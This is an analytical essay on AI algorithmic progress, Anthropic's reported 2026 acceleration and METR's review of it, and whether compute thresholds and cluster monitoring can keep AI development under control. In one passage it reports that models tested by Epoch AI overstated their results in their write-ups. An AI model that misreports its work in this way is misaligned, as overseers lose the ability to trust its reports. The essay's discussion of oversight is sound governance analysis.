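GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Byrnes has in mind about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth as much. The largest run in the xLSTM study used four times that smaller amount. Ten A100s could do 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about ten weeks at their rated speed, and tens of thousands of groups could afford such a run. Byrnes thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are would help only marginally.

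The warning signs might still be public. Byrnes thinks progress towards the new method depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and post the results openly. The danger would then be that nobody takes the papers seriously. A monitor would have to pick out the important paper from thousands with similar claims.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a weaker version of the method would come first. Developers would run it on huge clusters to make up for its inefficiency, and would combine it with language models, well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt also questioned how quickly such a system would pass through the range of human ability. Judging from DeepMind's Go programs, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play might take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Greenblatt's scenario seems more likely if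 the early version benefits from scale at all, because companies with enormous clusters would have a strong incentive to try it.

The record of other challengers is also weak evidence against a sudden replacement. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* observed that Mamba, xLSTM and RWKV, another recurrent design, have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, and inferred that they all face the same bottleneck. Another replied that the bottleneck might lie in the approach they all share. If so, their failures are little evidence about how a method that learns in a completely different way would perform.

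Past efficiency gains also leave open whether a new method could reach human level on as few as ten chips. Such a method would break the pattern in language models, where the largest measured gains, from the transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, grew with compute and mattered most in large runs. Byrnes estimates that other changes to the core learning method since 2018 have added less than a factor of 10. As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from engineering for the particular set-up, and only 5 from better learning methods. Byrnes concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do, so a new approach could mature quickly too. But the split is a rough guess,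 and Byrnes admits that the history of language models is weak evidence about a different kind of AI.

Cheaper computing has made the scenario somewhat more plausible. Another commenter estimated in 2025 that a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 by 2030. Until recently, few researchers could have afforded to test a brain-like method at that scale, so the fact that nobody has found one is less reassuring than it seems.

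Still, Byrnes does not defend the compute figure in the essay, and it rests largely on a personal view of how the brain works. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software. They have since produced major results on open problems in mathematics, so they may well contribute more to finding the next method than Byrnes expected. The developers who run the most capable models would then be the most likely to find it, and monitors watch those developers most closely.

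### Is a hybrid still a transformer?

Whether the transformer still dominates depends on how the term is defined, since the same models qualify under some definitions and not others. Soule describes Granite's design as "only partially transformer-based", while *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* calls a mixture of full and linear attention a "hybrid Transformer". In Manifold's forecasting question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a transformer must pass information between tokens mainly through attention layers, and linear attention counts.

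| Model | Has some full attention | Mostly attention, counting linear | Mostly full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nemotron 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Granite 4.0 | Yes | No | No |

The middle test separates K3 from Nemotron 3 with little mathematical basis, since linear attention and Mamba both keep a fixed-size state and have similar equations. The strongest open-weight model of July 2026 was no longer a transformer by the strictest test. Almost any design could count as a transformer by the loosest test if it kept a single layer of full attention, so the claim of transformer dominance would mean very little.

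For forecasting, whether a hybrid counts as a transformer matters less than whether the old measurements still apply. A hybrid keeps much of the transformer around the attention layers, including the mixture of experts, and it still learns by predicting the next token. Developers can swap some layers, train a few small models and fit a new curve before they commit to a large run. Outsiders can do the same with an open model, because they can see which layers changed. For closed models, they have to rely on what the companies say. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei, who wrote in early 2025 that all models at the time used the basic transformer architecture, but an outsider could not tell if a leading company had since moved to a hybrid.

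The same ambiguity affects a bet between the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The bet's web page dates from March 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *transformers-bet*. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) puts the chance at 98%, though from only 19 forecasters. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the bet itself, has shown 64%.

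Some of that gap may reflect doubt about the bet's terms rather than the technology. Traders on Manifold asked whether hybrids would count and got no clear answer. One trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, and Rush reportedly said that such a model is a transformer if its experts are transformers. Because the bet's wording includes "Transformer-like", a hybrid such as K3 would probably count too, so the transformer side could win even if most of the attention in the winning model were linear.

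## The Claude models of 2026: gains kept inside a company

Moonshot and Nvidia published enough about their hybrids for outsiders to see which layers they had changed. Anthropic does not publish the design or parameter counts of its Claude models, whose scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Outsiders could see some of the scores, but they had to rely on Anthropic and one group of assessors it let in to learn what caused the faster rise.

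### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, the company plotted its models' scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Earlier scores had risen along a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview's score was well above that line.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the size of the jump in two ways. The first uses scores read off the chart by eye, which rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, to about 161. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months. The second uses Anthropic's own fit, which shows growth of 67.4 points a year since Opus 4.6. That is 4.28 times the old rate, so two months of growth equal 8.6 months at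 the old rate.

These estimates don't quite agree, because two months at 67.4 points a year would add 11 points, not 8. The fit also depends heavily on where the new trend starts. When Anthropic started it one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth was only 1.86 times as fast as before. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line.

Anthropic wrote that "the gains we can identify are confidently attributable to human research". It had interviewed the people involved to confirm that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. The company admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail but did not tell the public what the advances were.

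### A discovery or a larger training run?

Mythos Preview is larger than any Opus or Sonnet model, so it should score above a trend based on those models, as Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos #3*. Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's overall chip supply that the training run took about 10^27 FLOP. According to Forecasting AI Futures, that would be in line with the long-run growth of the field's largest runs, but it could still be unusually large for Anthropic. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend also fits an explanation based on size, because a method that improved every model should have raised Opus 4.7's score too, unless it came too late for that model.

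A rough calculation shows how much extra compute would have been enough. OpenAI's tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 came with a rise of 11.4 points on the public index. Two months at Anthropic's old pace would have brought about 2.6 of the 8 points, which leaves 5.4 to explain:

extra compute = 10^(5.4 / 11.4) ≈ 3 times

So a run about three times larger than the trend implied might have produced the whole jump without any discovery. The calculation uses a slope from another company and mixes two versions of the index, so the true factor could easily be 2 or 10.

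The two explanations may also be the same. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worked out how to train a model of this size usefully. That would be a real advance, but like the scale-dependent gains of earlier years, it would bring little benefit in small training runs. An outsider would need the training compute of both models to distinguish such an advance from a bigger budget, and Anthropic published neither figure.

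In a third reading, the technologist Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead, while the field as a whole had kept its old pace. Greenblatt doubted that the analysis was meaningful, and Forecasting AI Futures reported that at least one converted score didn't match the public one. Even if Naam was right about the field, anyone forecasting the next Claude model from earlier ones would have had to revise the forecast.

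### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They saw scores for unreleased models, training compute, and historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and they interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Chan and Huamani report that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but does receive access to their models.

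Most project staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR reports that growth on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models affected this estimate. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model had put the figure at about 1.7.

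METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but the yearly growth rate had not risen enough to explain the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of a podcast about recursive self-improvement. Shlegeris says METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, rather than on the scores.

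Shlegeris is probably right, but nobody outside the company can check. METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

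### How large an efficiency gain does this imply?

A doubling in the growth of capability implies much more than a doubling in the yearly efficiency gain. Suppose Anthropic's training compute used to grow fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew twelvefold. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, then scores that rise r times as fast require effective compute to grow by a factor of 12^r a year. Training compute still grows only fourfold, so efficiency has to supply the rest:

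yearly efficiency gain = 12^r / 4

| Growth in capability, relative to the old rate | Growth in effective compute per year | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12× | 3× |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 25× | 6× |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 32× | 8× |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate from the index) | 112× | 28× |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 1,728× | 432× |

The fourfold and threefold starting rates are illustrative, and "efficiency" here includes better data, reinforcement learning and longer answers. But the dispute between Ord and METR matters because, in the table, the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 changes the implied efficiency gain from 8 to 28.

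METR had the data to replace these assumptions with real figures. Its full analysis estimated how much compute, data and algorithmic progress each contributed to the acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about those estimates. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, called gains in compute efficiency "one very large component" of the acceleration, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

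### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that Chan and Huamani reproduce. McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and might have shown other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

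The argument has some force, because DeepSeek's published methods spread to other companies within months, and a full explanation of an efficiency gain is often most of what a competitor needs to reproduce it. But forecasters don't need that explanation. They could use a yearly figure for the compute needed to reach a fixed score, which would reveal little about Anthropic's methods. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

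An earlier episode shows how much a company's wording can conceal. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

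Both versions were below 2, so the public one was not false, but a reader could reasonably have assumed a figure like 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

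### AI assistance or more experiments?

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that people had made the Mythos advances, because METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and AI's contribution had grown since.

Little of the evidence for the 80% is public. The speed-up began around the time Claude could write code on its own for hours, and employees described large benefits. One told METR that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

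Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress has sped up but gives AI less of the credit. Trying ten ideas also takes compute for ten experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute for research. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

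Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. They have four times as many ideas ready to test, so the company has good reason to give them four times as much compute. The extra labour multiplies the pace of progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1, and the extra compute multiplies it by 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Together they make progress four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% is divided in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44%, research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

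The result assumes that Anthropic could get more research compute at a constant price. If extra chips had become much more expensive, the company would have bought fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute to bring AI's share back to 80%. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic might have been slow to move compute into research. For this to bring the share back to 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the worthwhile change after a year, which seems unlikely given how closely it manages its chips.

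The exponent of 0.55 is uncertain. In an informal poll in April, 130 Anthropic employees estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about a 40-fold increase in productivity. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that a 3.5-fold increase would be enough. Since 3.5^0.55 and 40^0.19 both equal about 2, METR's guess corresponds to an exponent of 0.55 and Anthropic's calculation to one of 0.19.

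By the autumn, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With research compute held fixed, that would make progress 3.9 times as fast under the higher exponent and 1.6 times as fast under the lower one. METR's estimate of 2 is between them. However, self-reported productivity is too unreliable to settle the matter, and a lower exponent would mean that compute accounted for an even larger share of the progress.

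Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If the additional experiments were worth running only because Claude could write the code for them, METR could reasonably credit the experiments' results to AI. The distinction still matters to outsiders because chips are much easier to observe than productivity. If experiments drive the gains, a company's growing stock of chips could be a warning sign even when its training runs stay the same size.

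### Less compute than outsiders thought

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

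For comparison, 10^26 FLOP is about five times the compute used for GPT-4 in 2022 and 2.6 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

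The wording allows for much larger training runs, because "most" refers to the number of models, and a small Haiku counts as much as the largest model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than that. Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 FLOP for Mythos Preview could therefore still be right, and the model's size could still explain its jump.

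If Opus 4.6 was below the line, its gain over GPT-4 can be roughly estimated. It scored about 27 points more than GPT-4 on the public index. At 11.4 points for every tenfold increase in compute, that is equivalent to about 230 times GPT-4's compute. At most a factor of 5 came from actual compute, which leaves a factor of at least 47 for everything else, or a little under fourfold a year over the three years between the two releases.

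That is well within the range researchers had estimated from public models. The calculation includes the benefit of long reasoning, but the training total leaves out the compute that this reasoning uses. The calculation also mixes two versions of the index again. Still, it suggests that a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP needn't imply an extraordinary efficiency gain over the whole period.

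The disclosure also worried people who want to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN points out that some plans treat publishing algorithmic advances as safe because authorities would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be big enough to use those advances.

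### Can outsiders follow research done by AI?

AI systems could make monitoring harder if they began to find efficiency gains faster than outsiders could measure them, but they did poorly in the most direct test so far. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

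Anthropic's own figures look more impressive because they measure something different. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Claude led 26% of the work in August and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Earlier in the year it had led almost none, and people still supervised the work in August. Leading work can mean running and debugging an experiment that a person thought of, and a model could do much of that without inventing a training method.

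OpenAI's data support this distinction. According to *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. METR likewise understood that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

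For now, AI seems to speed up research mainly by letting people try more ideas. This would tend to produce many modest gains, which outsiders could hardly detect individually but could see in the overall trend. A discovery by an AI system working alone would be harder to anticipate, and Epoch AI's test is some evidence that models were not close to making one in October. But the models in such tests are weaker than those companies use internally. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic's December charts show three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November one scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

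Outsiders also learn of gains late. METR dated the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025 and reported it 13 months later. At twice the old speed, the company would have made more than two years' worth of progress in that time. Earlier clues included the April system card and Anthropic's report that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to METR's July note, one reason is that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, and another is that much of the extra code may be worth little.

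Anthropic's September measurements could shorten the delay if the company keeps publishing them. They also cover how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute. In one week in July, 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. That figure helps outsiders judge Anthropic's priorities, but Tadepalli's argument depends on how fast total research compute is growing, which can't be calculated from one week's split. None of the three measurements gives the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

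### Secrecy and architecture

Anthropic has not published the architecture of its 2026 models, so outsiders can't tell whether they are standard transformers, hybrids or a less familiar design. Better training text, better reinforcement learning or a replacement for attention could have produced the same rise in scores. The models are therefore poor evidence either that a new architecture surprised forecasters or that a shared architecture kept progress predictable.

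Even if every Claude model is an ordinary transformer, that did not help outsiders measure the gain, because they lacked parameter and token counts like those DeepSeek had published for V3. They know more about Kimi K3, despite its less conventional design, than about any Claude model.

Alongside its September measurements, Anthropic announced that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could find out whether the architecture had changed and how much compute each model took. What others learned would depend on what Anthropic allowed the evaluators to publish.

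## Compute thresholds in law and in proposed agreements

Laws in the European Union and California use training compute to decide which AI developers have to assess severe risks and report on them. Some proposed international agreements would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. If developers learn to build the same model with a tenth of the compute, it could fall below both kinds of threshold and be just as dangerous.

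### The European and Californian lines

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses a systemic risk. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Heim and Koessler point out that the provider can contest the presumption by trying to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

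The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the Act contains no formula for doing so, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in April 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish a transparency report for each model they release. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the bill became law, describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also requires developers to report critical incidents to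 the state, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold.

All these rules rely on developers' own compute figures. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to check how much compute a training run used.

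### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. But it has practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, early enough to tighten security, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26 FLOP.

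They therefore recommend compute as an initial filter. Once a model crosses the threshold, regulators should use tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. EU law already treats online platforms this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its systemic risks, although the number of users is a poor measure of how much harm the platform does.

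Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can't evade a compute threshold by using less compute without losing capability, but this holds only if the architecture and training method stay fixed. Both can vary widely even among transformers. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B were about equally good, but Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP put it above the European threshold and DeepSeek's 3.7 × 10^24 left it below. The Commission could still have designated DeepSeek's model, but the threshold would not have caught it automatically.

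Thresholds based on pretraining compute can also miss gains from later training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later stages usually added only about 1%. They thought improvements at those stages were unlikely to lift a model past several generations of larger ones, and suggested that regulators could allow a safety margin of about a factor of ten. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 that September. Reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, which was enough to use up the whole margin at once.

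The EU's explanatory text counts later training stages toward the total, but this makes little difference. DeepSeek's extra training for R1 took only 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, so R1 would still have been far below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that distillation and synthetic data can also take a lot of compute that current rules often leave out. When the EU drafted the Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to capability.

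### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who described the hardware lottery, thinks the link between compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the link "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

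Parameter counts overstate the difference in compute, though, and the legal thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much, which is still a large difference for two transformers released less than a year apart.

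Hooker also objects that no government has justified its chosen threshold and that the rules for counting compute are vague. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, an estimate based on active parameters and training tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters instead gives 6.0 × 10^25, well above it. The lower figure is much closer to the computation the chips performed, which seems the natural reading of the law, but the law should specify which parameters to count.

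The most serious objection to compute thresholds, made by Hooker, is that a new architecture can make any of them irrelevant. Hooker also expects the next significant efficiency gain to require a new architecture, but so far that looks wrong. Reasoning and DeepSeek's methods both weakened the link between compute and capability without replacing the basic transformer. A compute threshold can therefore go out of date even if nobody replaces the transformer.

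Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to pick out models for further testing. A filter can be crude if better tests follow it. This answers the complaint about harmless models that cross the threshold, since testing can clear them. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't select them for testing.

### Which way should the line move?

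Both sides agree that regulators have to keep updating the threshold, but regulators can't simply lower it each year. Efficiency gains let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But those gains, along with cheaper chips, also let more small developers reach dangerous capabilities, and a lower threshold would put heavy duties on many of them. Researchers may also learn that models just above the threshold are fairly safe, which would be a reason to raise it.

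The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time.

Heim and Koessler describe an alternative in which the threshold adjusts automatically, staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold would rise with the leading developers' budgets. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold, a model just below the threshold will have twelve times as much effective compute as one just below it a year earlier. The rule would continue to cover the biggest developers,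 but the models it exempted would become increasingly capable.

Hooker recommends a threshold set each year at a percentile of the properties of that year's models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. The index is more important, because a percentile of compute alone would have the same weakness as a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run.

Heim and Koessler advise against writing the law in terms of effective compute for now, although this could in principle avoid the problem. There is no agreed measure of performance, nobody can reliably calculate effective compute before training, and checking it may require access to a company's trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and recommends a mechanism for updating it.

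### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10^26 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, that would keep 100,000 of them busy for a month. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 1,000 chips for a month, or about $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time until 10^24 FLOP is enough is

years = ln(100) / ln(r)

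The table uses the yearly rates estimated from public models, with the highest rounded to 60. The last column also assumes a new design that cuts the compute needed 30-fold at the start, which leaves a further reduction of 100/30, or about 3.3-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP suffices | Years with a 30-fold jump at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 0.7 |
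| 16× | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 0.3 |

A later jump would be worse for regulators. After two years of 3× annual gains, the capability would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and regulators would expect to have another 2.2 years. A 30-fold jump then would cut the requirement to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, leaving them no time.

Cheaper chips let more developers afford the computation a capability takes, even though the number of operations stays the same. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price of the chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP would fall from $1.5 million to less than $400,000 over the 4.2 years in the first row.

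The two fastest rates, both from MIRI, describe catching up with an existing model and probably don't apply to the most capable models. The first developer to reach a new level of capability has no model at that level to distill, and may well use an inefficient method and a lot of compute. So the first model with a dangerous capability could exceed the threshold while copies made a year later stay below it. The rates of 3× and 6× are a better guide to when a new capability will take less compute than a threshold.

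Vladimir Nesov made a related point in reply to backslashN, who feared that Anthropic's disclosure had undermined agreements based on compute. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, he argued, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. The training compute and the factor of three are both guesses, but they illustrate how even a substantial efficiency gain can leave the strongest models out of reach of small clusters for some time.

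### Could regulators watch the research instead?

Regulators might try to limit or monitor the experiments that lead to efficiency gains, rather than adjust the threshold afterwards. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, examined how many past innovations a cap on research compute would have prevented. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper.

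Training the transformer and all the comparison models took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250,000 of the European threshold, on one machine with eight chips. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute, in many cases because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Engineers could check those with short tests, though some tests needed a lot of chips.

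Caps might do even less than this suggests, because researchers who faced one would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. But the published papers leave out failed attempts and much of the later large-scale testing. Barnett also gave every innovation the same weight, which matters a great deal here because the transformer, the largest gain anyone has measured, could easily have been developed under either cap.

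Research compute may become easier to limit. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in this group will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap near that level could slow progress. But Barnett's sample covers only published pretraining methods. The leading companies may have needed more compute for their own discoveries, and reinforcement learning may follow a different pattern.

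Monitoring research compute is less drastic than capping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the chip-hours and purpose of every job on its chips, and publish the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

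A log like this would show when a company was shifting chips into research. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic suggests that this would be a useful warning, because experiments may drive much of the acceleration. But the log would not single out a small experiment that later proved important. On chips as fast as DeepSeek's, the original transformer experiments would take about 30 chip-hours, compared with 2.788 million for training DeepSeek-V3. An auditor could see the transformer's entry in the log and have no reason to investigate it.

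### When small clusters are enough

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could entirely lose the ability to restrain AI development. He considers an agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that undermines the threshold. Barnett concentrates on training because it is easier to control than use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the model can then run on a few.

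Efficiency gains would weaken the agreement. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually a developer could train a model with the capability they feared on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

If the agreement exempted clusters of up to 16 chips, a 16-chip cluster running for a year at the speed of DeepSeek's chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^23 operations. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would be achievable on that cluster after 5.7 years if compute efficiency improved 3× a year, or after 1.5 years at 60×. Lowering the exemption to eight chips would delay this by less than eight months even at the slower rate, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller installations. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and controlling AI through compute would no longer be feasible.

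Developers could get there sooner by linking several exempt clusters over the internet. A new paradigm of the kind Byrnes expects, which would train a human-level system on one gaming card, would get them there immediately. Barnett calls that possibility more speculative, but says both ordinary efficiency gains and new paradigms are "almost impossible" to reverse. Researchers would still know the methods even if a government seized their chips.

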